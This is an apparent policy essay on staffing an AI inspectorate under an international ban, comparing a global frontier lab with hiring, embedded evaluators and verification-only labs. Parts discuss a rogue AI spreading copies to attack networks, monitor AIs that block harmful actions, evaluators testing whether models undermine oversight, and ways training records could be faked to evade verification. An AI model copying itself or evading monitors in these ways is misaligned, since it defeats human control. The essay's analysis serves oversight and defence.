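Chip bans and sanctions work too slowly to stop an AI system that is already attacking computer networks. If the system runs in one known data centre, its owner or the local authorities can cut the power without help from AI. But since a few chips are enough to run a model, copies might be running in many unknown places. Defenders would then have to keep finding the copies and fixing the security flaws those copies were using, fast enough to keep up with the attack. Human teams would probably be too slow, and a much weaker AI might miss flaws the attacking system could find.

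Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made an early version of this argument to the US Senate in July 2023. He called for several highly secure laboratories, under multilateral oversight, to research countermeasures against rogue AI. Having several labs would avoid relying entirely on one.

Bengio has since worked on a narrower defence. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025, is developing an AI that would predict whether another system's planned action was likely to cause harm and, if so, block it. Bengio has said that this AI must be at least as smart as the system it checks. That would eventually require a frontier model, though LawZero planned to start from open models that others had trained. The safeguard also works only if installed, and a violator could leave it out.

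Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could first use AI to exploit weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. These are good reasons not to rely on defence alone, but they do not show that a capable defender would be useless. An enforcer facing an attack would surely want the best one available.

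### Borrowing a defender

An enforcer that needed a frontier model could use a company's instead of developing its own. Like an outside tester, it would need a version without safeguards and the right to train it further. It would also need enough chips to run many copies. Its staff would have to practise with the model before an emergency, so that they wouldn't be learning how to get the most out of it during an attack.

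The enforcer would also need to keep its access to AI models during a political dispute, because a company can close the enforcer's account and the company's government can order it to. To guard against this, the enforcer could keep copies of several companies' model weights in its own secure data centre, under a treaty that allowed their use in agreed emergencies. Using models from rival countries would reduce the risk that one hidden flaw affected all of them.

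For most defensive work, borrowed models would probably work as well as the enforcer's own. The people who run banks, hospitals and power grids know their systems and would have to make most of the repairs themselves. They would need a good model quickly, no matter who built it. As long as companies keep developing frontier models, an enforcer with guaranteed access to all of them might be better equipped than a lab with only its own line of models.

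A total halt would make borrowing models less reliable. Lawful models would stay about as capable as they were when the halt began, while a secret project might build something more capable. A global lab that obeyed the same limits would have no better model to offer. Only a lab with an exemption could try to stay ahead, and it would have to keep making its models more capable without knowing how far the secret project had got.

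Defenders might be able to make up for having a weaker model by running far more copies of it and giving each one more computing time. If a violator had 1,000 hidden chips and a coalition could use even a tenth of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, the coalition would have about 2,000 times as many. Researchers don't know how large a gap in ability this would offset, but they could begin to measure it by having many copies of a weaker existing model defend a simulated network against a few copies of a stronger one.

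## Would running a frontier lab weaken the ban?

It could, though how much depends on whether the lab competes with today's AI companies or replaces them. A lab with an exemption would keep making discoveries that the ban exists to prevent, and more people would hold secrets worth stealing. Designers have answers to these problems, but some of these would also reduce what inspectors could learn from the lab. Inspectors would also learn little from a lab far behind the frontier.

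### Advancing what the ban forbids

A ban gains time only if AI does not become much more dangerous in the meantime, and some plans for a lab would allow that to happen. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative accepts that the organisation running its lab might decide, after wide consultation, to relax its requirements for human control or even release a superintelligence deliberately.

Forethought concedes that its joint project would speed up AI. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence. In return, it would have a big enough lead to stop and start when it chose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the historical growth in the cost of leading training runs at about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, spending three times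 as much brings a run forward by about 15 months, and spending ten times as much by more than two and a half years. The project would later have to delay development by at least that long to cancel out the speed-up.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues give a better reply, which is that their lab could not train a restricted model on its own initiative. The inspecting agency would have to recommend the work, and a political council would have to authorise it. The lab's exemption would also shrink as the danger grew, because if AI advanced quickly and nobody had found a reliable way to control it, even the lab "would hold back from training the most powerful models possible".

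Limiting the lab's research depends on a council that can refuse both a lab eager to go further and the governments that paid for it. The limit would also leave the lab's staff unable to warn inspectors about inventions beyond the point where they had stopped. The 1946 consultants wanted their research on explosives to provide that kind of warning.

### Sharing secrets among members

A lab can leak model weights, which fit on a hard drive, or methods, which people carry in their heads. If a method as powerful as the transformer leaked, a secret project that had needed 10,000 chips would need only about 1,400, and satellites might miss a project that small.

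Forethought expects a project with several member countries to be harder to secure than a purely American one, though government involvement might make it more secure than a private company. Proposals for multinational projects usually address this risk with strict rules and a short list of members. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would vet staff more rigorously than the most sensitive nuclear and biological laboratories do, and have member states pass laws against leaks. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the European think tank CFG, would start with the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries that joined later might get a lower tier of membership, with less access to sensitive technology.

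Restricting membership to a few countries would make the lab's secrets safer, but a ban needs wider membership to work well. China has about 15% of the world's AI computing power, so a ban that excluded it would leave a large gap in coverage. If China joined the ban but not the lab, its government would have little reason to trust inspectors trained at the lab. If it joined both, it would learn whatever the lab learned. The IAEA limits a similar problem by keeping weapon designs from most of its inspectors, but a lab can hardly keep its methods from its own researchers.

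Members would also expect something in return for their funding. Abecassis and colleagues suggest sharing research findings regularly among members, and argue that a group of states with different interests would find it hard to withhold technology from everyone else. They count this as an advantage because they want the benefits of AI to spread, but if the lab exists to support a ban, it could end up spreading the technology the ban is meant to contain. Even selling access to a finished model carries some risk, since outsiders could distil it into a smaller one.

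### The agency that Congress split

An organisation that promotes a technology may be reluctant to police it. From 1954, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power stations and decide whether those stations were safe. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded it as regulator, the AEC devoted most of its attention and resources to weapons and promoting nuclear power.

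The NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* recounts an early dispute over a new type of reactor in Michigan. In 1956 the AEC's own safety advisers had doubts about the design. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners then voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before it started the reactor. One of the three admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do."

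Congress considered separating the two jobs even then. Committee staff advised against it, mainly because they expected that a body that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. The 1946 consultants had predicted much the same.

By the late 1960s, reactors had grown so large that a meltdown might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested properly. The AEC had planned an experimental reactor to test them, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. Its own regulators and safety advisers complained. In small tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so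 the tests proved little about real plants. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

The agency had plenty of expertise. Researchers in its own test programme had discovered the problem, and scientists at its laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the cooling rules it then issued. But the agency was asking President Nixon to back breeder reactors at the time, and power companies were demanding faster licensing, so it did not welcome bad news. A global lab might similarly be the first to discover a danger and have the most to lose by announcing it.

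By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to the NRC. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), cited growing criticism of "a basic conflict" between the AEC's roles. The committee also wanted one agency to coordinate all federal energy research, and after the oil embargo of 1973–74 Nixon wanted reactors licensed faster. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened the following January, according to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025). About 6,300 employees went to the research agency and nearly 2,000 to the NRC. The NRC thus began with people who had gained their expertise at an organisation that developed reactors, so the split does not show that a regulator can recruit such people without a developer to draw them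 from.

### Why the IAEA has kept both jobs

The IAEA still handles both nuclear power and nuclear verification, which *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* lists as major programmes. Its inspectors missed a great deal in Iraq, but mostly because they lacked access and information. There is little sign that they were protecting the nuclear industry.

The IAEA's conflict is milder than the AEC's was. The IAEA helps others build power stations, so an adverse finding does not usually delay its own projects. A global lab operating alongside private companies would have a worse conflict than either agency, because its inspectors would be judging its competitors. They might be too harsh on those companies and too lenient on their own lab. Under the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the lab would also have a financial interest, because it would earn money both by licensing its technology and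 by issuing compliance certificates.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues avoid much of this by keeping the lab separate from the inspecting agency. However, inspectors who never work in the lab will not learn much from it. Staff could move back and forth between the two bodies, but an inspector who hoped to return to the lab might hesitate to criticise it.

### Who controls a monopoly

If only one lab could build the most capable AI, the people who controlled it might gain enormous power. Governments that feared those people would have a reason to reject the ban or start a secret project, so how the lab is governed affects whether the ban holds. Concentration of power is one of Forethought's main hesitations about a joint project, at least compared with well-regulated companies. Forethought considers a project run by the United States alone even more dangerous.

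Forethought's plan has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. But decisions about a model's basic aims, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

Such rules need careful drafting. The plan reserves 23% of the shares for later buyers, including companies, and companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of the reserved shares and the organisation counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds, leaving the founders' consent as the only check.

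Two safeguards would back up the voting rules. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, so that unlocking them required at least six founders. A standard way to divide such a key is to choose a polynomial curve of degree five that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, while five reveal nothing about it. This protects stored weights better than a running model, because running a model requires decrypting its weights. A host government that seized a data centre would also try to disable the kill switch.

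Other plans rely more on people inside the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, written for a lab under the US government, proposes a board of technical experts with legal power to refuse a new training run. Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a dissenter could appoint a representative and remain anonymous. Separate teams would measure and manage catastrophic risk, and another division would prepare for attempts by insiders to seize power. CFG proposes two independent expert boards to give public feedback on the lab's mission and on its decisions to scale up and deploy models, though member countries would keep the final say.

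Most of these arrangements protect members from each other or from the lab's own leadership, and do much less for non-member countries. Forethought admits that its proposed founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. Its plan offers cooperative non-members a tenth of the shares, cheap access to models and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no kill switch to enforce that promise.

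### What the frontier costs

An inspectorate is cheap compared with a frontier lab. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* sets the agency's regular operating budget at €436.1 million a year. This also covers work on nuclear power, safety and other matters, so the regular budget for safeguards is smaller. The table compares the IAEA's budget with those of two proposed labs and with estimates that Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025.

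| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| IAEA regular operating budget, all programmes | €436 million a year |
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion in 2025, projected to reach $6.6 billion in 2028 |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion in 2025, projected to reach $20.6 billion in 2028 |
| Global Public Benefit AI Lab (Harnessing AI Risk Initiative) | At least $15 billion to start |
| CFG's lab | €30–35 billion over the first three years |
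| AI infrastructure spending by American companies | Over $300 billion expected in 2025 |

CFG's lab would cost €10–12 billion a year, roughly 23 to 27 times the IAEA's regular operating budget. Governments do not reliably pay even their share of the IAEA's budget. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), members still owed the IAEA €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of the contributions it had requested. An inspectorate can postpone some work if a payment is late, but a lab that missed a year of chip purchases might never catch up.

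The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative expected its budget to need a five- to tenfold increase every year unless somebody found much more efficient methods. At that rate, the initial $15 billion would grow to $75–150 billion in the second year. At the historical growth rate of 2.4-fold, it would grow to $36 billion, which is still more than most governments would pay for research.

Nobody knows how much the leading training run will cost in 2030. Extending the projection by Abecassis and colleagues to that year gives about $38 billion, while Forethought expects about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The first projection may be too low. Abecassis and colleagues estimated $1.1 billion for the leading run of 2026, but note that Amodei had expected $5–10 billion.

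A global lab would not need to match the companies' total spending to train frontier models. Companies also buy chips to serve paying customers, and a lab that trained models mainly for research would need far fewer chips. It would still need enough for frontier training runs, the many experiments that precede them, and the attempts that fail.

### Could a new lab catch up?

Critics of a new joint lab expect it to stay two or three model generations behind the leaders unless the leaders stop. In a blueprint for such a lab, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of middle powers, which they call "bridge powers", could build frontier models together. The 29 people behind the blueprint include Bengio and Segerie, who now considers a joint lab the wrong priority.

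They argue first that a group of countries can afford a training run that no member could afford alone, because the run costs the same however many countries share the bill. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents in known AI clusters, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. But the European Union planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Those chips would be enough for a very large training run, but they would make up only about 2.5% of the 20 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. The plan also assumes that the United States will keep selling the chips.

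The argument about talent is similar. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues think good salaries, large computers and an ethical mission could bring many of them home. But the 87 include people from other countries who work for American companies, and a highly cited researcher may not know how to manage a frontier training run. Abecassis and colleagues also suggest that Meta, which seemed to fall behind despite having plenty of chips and data, did so partly because it had too few leading researchers. That supports their view that talent is essential, but it also shows that a lab with a huge budget can still lack talent.

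The blueprint cites DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as examples of success at low cost. Both spent less than the leading labs and built comparable models, though the blueprint acknowledges that these were not as good. It also says the partners would probably need significantly more investment to keep up as the frontier advances. There is therefore better evidence that the partners could build a lab near the frontier than at it.

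A lab near the frontier might be good enough if violators were further behind. But a lab two generations behind might build models weaker than those anyone can download. By the blueprint's estimates, the best open models in late 2025 trailed closed ones by roughly three to six months or more. Inspectors who wanted to study a capable model could download an open one.

### A new competitor or a merger

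A new lab operating alongside private companies would add little to the race while it trailed them, but it would also have little to teach inspectors about the newest methods. If it caught up, its staff would have the right experience, but the race would have another competitor. In either case, the lab would not have a monopoly on power, because the private companies would still be operating.

A lab formed by merging the leading companies under a halt would have very different strengths and weaknesses.

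| Objection | New lab beside companies | Companies merged under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI | Slightly, unless it catches up | Depends almost entirely on its own restraint |
| Leaks secrets | Rivals may already know many of them | It would hold nearly all of them |
| Polices badly | Would judge its competitors | Would have to accept inspection of itself |
| Concentrates power | Little | Severely |
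| Falls short of the frontier | Likely | No, at least at first |

The merger would solve the problem of competence, because the lab would start with the companies' engineers, chips and records. The lab might also cost much less to run, since the frontier would stop moving under a halt and the lab would not have to multiply its spending each year. Repeating a training run on the scale projected for 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion plus salaries, and less as hardware improved. The lab could repeat such a run every few years to keep its staff in practice, without trying to build anything more capable.

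Merging rival companies into one global lab would be extremely difficult, because the companies would have to give up their independence and governments would have to agree on who controlled the lab. Forethought's offer to fund larger training runs might persuade the companies to join, but larger runs are the opposite of a halt. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would let participating companies keep developing their own models within agreed limits and pay them a share of the revenue, so it would not fully merge them.

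Inspectors would also have the new task of checking whether each run inside a merged lab stayed within what the council had authorised. The people best able to help them would be the lab's own employees.

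## Can the expertise be supplied without a global lab?

Most of the expertise can be supplied without a global lab, as long as companies keep developing frontier models. An inspectorate can hire people from those companies, place its own staff inside them, borrow specialists from governments and pay a separate laboratory to build its tools. A long halt in frontier development would make this harder, because the companies would stop producing people with fresh experience. But violators would lose practice too, and much of the inspectors' knowledge would last for decades.

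### What a government salary can buy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind on its technical staff. The British science department, DSIT, wrote in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had access agreements with the major developers. The 1946 consultants doubted that able people would join an agency that only polices. The institute does research as well as testing, which probably helps it recruit, but it attracts such people without building frontier models.

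Most of the institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary. Companies pay their best researchers far more. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is more than 500 years' pay at the top of the institute's range. Few people get such offers, but the few hundred researchers who matter most to frontier development are the most likely to get them.

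In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would pay 100 people at the top of the range for about eight years, not counting pensions and computing. It would cover about a seventh of the cost of the leading training run of 2026, which Abecassis and colleagues estimated at $1.1 billion.

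Staff numbers don't show how long people stay. Someone who left a company two years ago hasn't seen the methods it has adopted since, so a testing body has to keep recruiting even if nobody leaves. It also needs the companies' cooperation. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. An inspectorate backed by a treaty could demand access that the institute has to negotiate.

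### Evaluators inside the companies

Inspectors who work inside a company can keep up with its methods without developing anything themselves. They can also see problems that don't appear in the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model by its own staff. An inspector would not learn those procedures by working in a global lab.

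Six METR employees began working at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to understand its systems as well as it does. The six have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to remove information in categories fixed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

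METR may tell readers when Anthropic has used this right and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. This protection is useful but limited. In METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, some of the deletions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four groups, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic and with the position of American nuclear inspectors.

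| Arrangement | What the outsiders do | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, with broad access | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Study for four months whether models undermine oversight | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks | OpenAI may request redactions and bars results on models used only inside the company |
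| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
| Resident inspectors at US nuclear plants | Watch daily operations | The regulator decides |

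OpenAI's terms leave large gaps in Transluce's access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. In return, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full, unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing.

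The limits on whom evaluators can talk to may do more damage. Apollo's six evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

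According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work and that the programme falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

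Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the pilot's limits as essential, and Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's six specialists have the right skills, but they may therefore finish four months of work without determining whether the models can act against users. Training their own frontier model would not have given them the answer.

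### The inspector down the corridor

American nuclear law deals with many of these problems. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside AI developers, like the inspectors the NRC has stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978. NRC regulations require a plant's owner to give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. The NRC pays the inspectors, publishes their reports and decides whether material the owner calls confidential stays secret. It also limits their time at one site, normally to seven years, so that they don't become too close to the people they watch.

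The NRC trains inspectors without building power reactors itself. They learn partly on full-size control-room simulators, and the rest from colleagues and at the plants. This works well for a technology that changes slowly. An AI inspector's training would go out of date much faster, so postings would have to be shorter, or inspectors would need to move between companies often enough to compare the companies' methods.

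The number of inspectors needed seems manageable. Placing six at each of 20 developers would take 120 people, equal to about 2.4% of the technical staff at the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 5,000. Together, those inspectors would see more kinds of training run than the staff of any single global lab would.

### Specialists on loan

States could also lend experts to an AI inspectorate, as they do to the IAEA through its support programmes. Governments already employ many of the people needed to track chips, including customs investigators, satellite analysts and electrical engineers. National laboratories could lend biologists and security specialists to help design model tests.

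Experts in frontier training would be harder to lend, because most of them work for companies. Nuclear-weapon states could lend the IAEA engineers from their own laboratories, but to send someone who had trained a frontier model, a government would have to persuade a company to release an employee. The company might choose whoever it could most easily spare. National institutes could employ such experts between assignments.

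Most candidates would also come from the United States or China. To reduce the risk of bias, the inspectorate could send specialists from both countries and have each write down a finding before discussing it with the others. Other governments would have good reason to believe a finding the specialists agreed on, and any disagreement would at least show everyone which evidence was in dispute.

### A laboratory that only builds checks

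A lab that worked only on verification would have plenty of research to do. Baker and colleagues list eleven open problems for the three layers of verification that depend on hardware. One is to check whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design. Another is to work out from the traffic between a cluster's chips whether the cluster ran only the declared job. Others concern tamper-proof server enclosures and small clusters that both sides can guard.

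Most of these problems need chip designers, network engineers and security specialists. Two clearly also need experience training AI models: spotting records faked to pass re-execution, and estimating the best achievable utilisation. The lab could study both on borrowed or rented chips and check its results against companies' records. Buying 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $30 million.

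Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military's research agency, could fund the work. Companies could volunteer their data centres for trials, and outside teams could compete to defeat the finished devices. None of this requires the members to share a frontier model or its methods.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a verification team that would do similar work inside a frontier lab. Under the plan, the project's leaders would keep the option of dropping out of the AGI race if they cannot build AGI safely. Having verification tools ready would make that option more realistic, because rivals could then check each other's restraint. The team could also test its tools on real frontier training runs and ask the lab's engineers how they would evade them.

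But a rival government would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device developed by an American AGI project, although the plan calls for international collaboration on standards and outsiders could inspect the designs. The work might also lose funding whenever the lab was short of money, as safety research did at the AEC. An independent lab could get much of the same benefit by sending its staff to several companies for a few months at a time.

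### How a skill disappears

Most of these arrangements rely on knowledge from companies that are still training new models. If a ban stopped that training, inspectors would lose their best source of current experience within a few years. A global lab exempt from the ban could keep training models, which is the strongest remaining reason to want one.

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied a similar problem in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American bomb designers they interviewed said they relied heavily on judgement. Their calculations simplified what happens in an explosion, so they needed a feel for which design changes were safe, which they gained by comparing their predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified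 sense be "uninvented". Someone could still build one later, but would have to redo part of the inventing instead of just copying.

The early history of the atomic bomb fits this view. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it. Yet the Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years after the war, and Britain did so nearly six years after formally deciding to build one. The Los Alamos laboratory had tested its first bomb little more than two years after opening. The comparison is rough, because both countries also had to build the plants that supplied the plutonium.

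A later American case is more troubling because the country lost a skill it was trying to keep. Around 2000, the United States decided to refurbish the W76, an old warhead containing a secret material code-named Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank, and that almost all the experts had left. Recovering the process contributed to a delay of about a year and cost nearly $70 million. Los Alamos later explained that the new factory had used a purer ingredient than the old factory had. Fogbank needed a particular impurity, and the original workers had not known that it mattered.

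AI training leaves a much better record than a factory does, since anyone with the code, data and suitable machines can repeat the steps. But the code may not show why its developers rejected other settings, or which small signs indicated that a run was going wrong. The companies should record this knowledge before a halt begins, while the people who have it still work there.

### Practice without new weapons

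The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since September 1992. Its Stockpile Stewardship Program maintains existing weapons through inspections, computer simulations and small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Engineers regularly take apart a few warheads to check for ageing. Designers can compare their calculations with records from more than 1,000 earlier tests. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on whether testing needs to resume.

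The programme has kept a body of experts employed for more than three decades, but it costs billions of dollars a year, and the trouble with Fogbank happened while it was running. Nobody can fully check whether the newer designers' judgement is as good as their predecessors' without a nuclear test. The programme therefore only partly solves the problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

An AI inspectorate could build a similar archive from the last lawful frontier runs, including the failed ones. Trainees could read a run's logs up to a certain day, predict what happened next and check their prediction against the record. They could also learn to tell a true training history from one their instructors had altered. Thieves would be tempted to steal the archive, so it would need at least as much protection as the models themselves.

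Trainees could still gain some practical skill under the MIRI draft's strict limits. Suppose they got approval to start a new model on 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3. At 40% utilisation, they could train for about 42 hours before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP. If failures were as frequent as in Meta's run, they would have to deal with about 14 interruptions in that time. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the exercise would cost about $1.4 million, and they could delete the weights afterwards.

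This would teach people how a large cluster behaves, how to spot a suspicious gap in its records, and how much of its speed a real job can use, but not how a more capable model behaves or which new methods improve results in a much longer training run. To learn that, an inspectorate would need past records or an exemption from the ban.

### Would violators forget as well?

A halt that worked would erode everyone's skills, and this loss of tacit knowledge would help the ban. A government that decided to break the halt after 20 years would have few people with recent experience, and its new team would have to relearn things that no manual explained. Failed runs would use up chips and time, giving inspectors more chances to notice the project.

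If a government cheated from the first day, however, its team would keep practising while the inspectors could only study old records. After ten years, the team might understand methods that the inspectors had never seen. But the government would have to hide its chips and staff all that time, and looking for those takes skills that a ban would not weaken. The inspectors would be at the greatest disadvantage after finding the project, when they had to judge how dangerous its work was.

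Even then, the inspectors would not have to reproduce what they found. The calutron veterans recognised a method more than four decades after they had used it. An AI engineer aged 30 at the start of a halt would be 65 after 35 years, so there is no reason to expect the inspectorate to run out of experienced people soon. They would still find it harder to recognise a new method than a revived old one.

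### Where the developers would go

A ban would remove much of the competition for recruits. Companies could no longer offer frontier research, although Scher expects they could keep serving existing models and would need engineers for that. Other staff would be looking for work when the inspectorate most needed people with current knowledge.

Some AI company employees would probably welcome work as inspectors. At least 1,200 of them signed the petition for a slowdown. If a tenth of those were qualified and willing to join, there would be enough for six inspectors at each of 20 developers. But signing a petition is much easier than changing careers, and not all the signatories are researchers. Many of their colleagues would resent a ban, and some might prefer to work on a secret project that paid well.

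Former developers might also be lenient with friends at their old companies. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and an inspectorate could send recruits to companies where they had never worked. It could keep others on a reserve list and pay them to train for a week each year and to help when inspectors found something they did not understand. The IAEA used weapon engineers in a similar way, but the inspectorate would not have to wait for a government to offer its experts.

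### When the expert is a model

Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Much of the practical knowledge would then be in models instead of people. This weakens the case for exempting a global lab to preserve human skill, because its employees would also mostly supervise AI systems and get less research experience themselves.

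A stored model remains available after human experts retire. If an inspectorate kept copies of lawful models for defence, it could also use them to explain a seized training program or suggest what its developers might try next, though people would have to check the advice.

A violator could use the same method, however. Anyone with a stolen copy of a model that could do AI research would have much of the skill that a halt was supposed to erode. If the treaty required everyone to delete such models, inspectors might lose their best source of advice while a thief still had a copy. The treaty should therefore let the inspectorate keep a few copies under guard. This exemption would be much narrower than a global lab's because it would allow no new frontier training.

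### Options against tasks

The ratings in this table are rough judgements and assume the inspectorate has a legal right of access, which the evaluators at OpenAI lack. Responding to violations includes both explaining the evidence and stopping a system that is already running.

| Option | Chip tracking | Model testing | Recognising research | Responding to violations | During a long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
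| Hiring from developers | Little extra help | Strong | Strong while their knowledge is fresh | Can explain evidence and run borrowed models | Skills fade slowly |
| Inspectors inside companies | Useful at declared sites | Strong, especially during training | Strong for current methods | Can give early warning | They see only permitted work |
| Specialists lent by states | Strong | Useful for biology and cyberattacks | Depends on who is available | Useful, since states hold most of the tools | Good for chips, weaker for new methods |
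| Verification-only lab | Strong, because it builds the devices | Can design tests but needs others' models | Limited to smaller experiments | Makes evidence easier to trust | Its own work can continue |
| Global lab | Little extra help | Strong, including repeat training | Strongest for testing methods at scale | Could supply its own defensive model | Stays in practice only if exempt from the ban |
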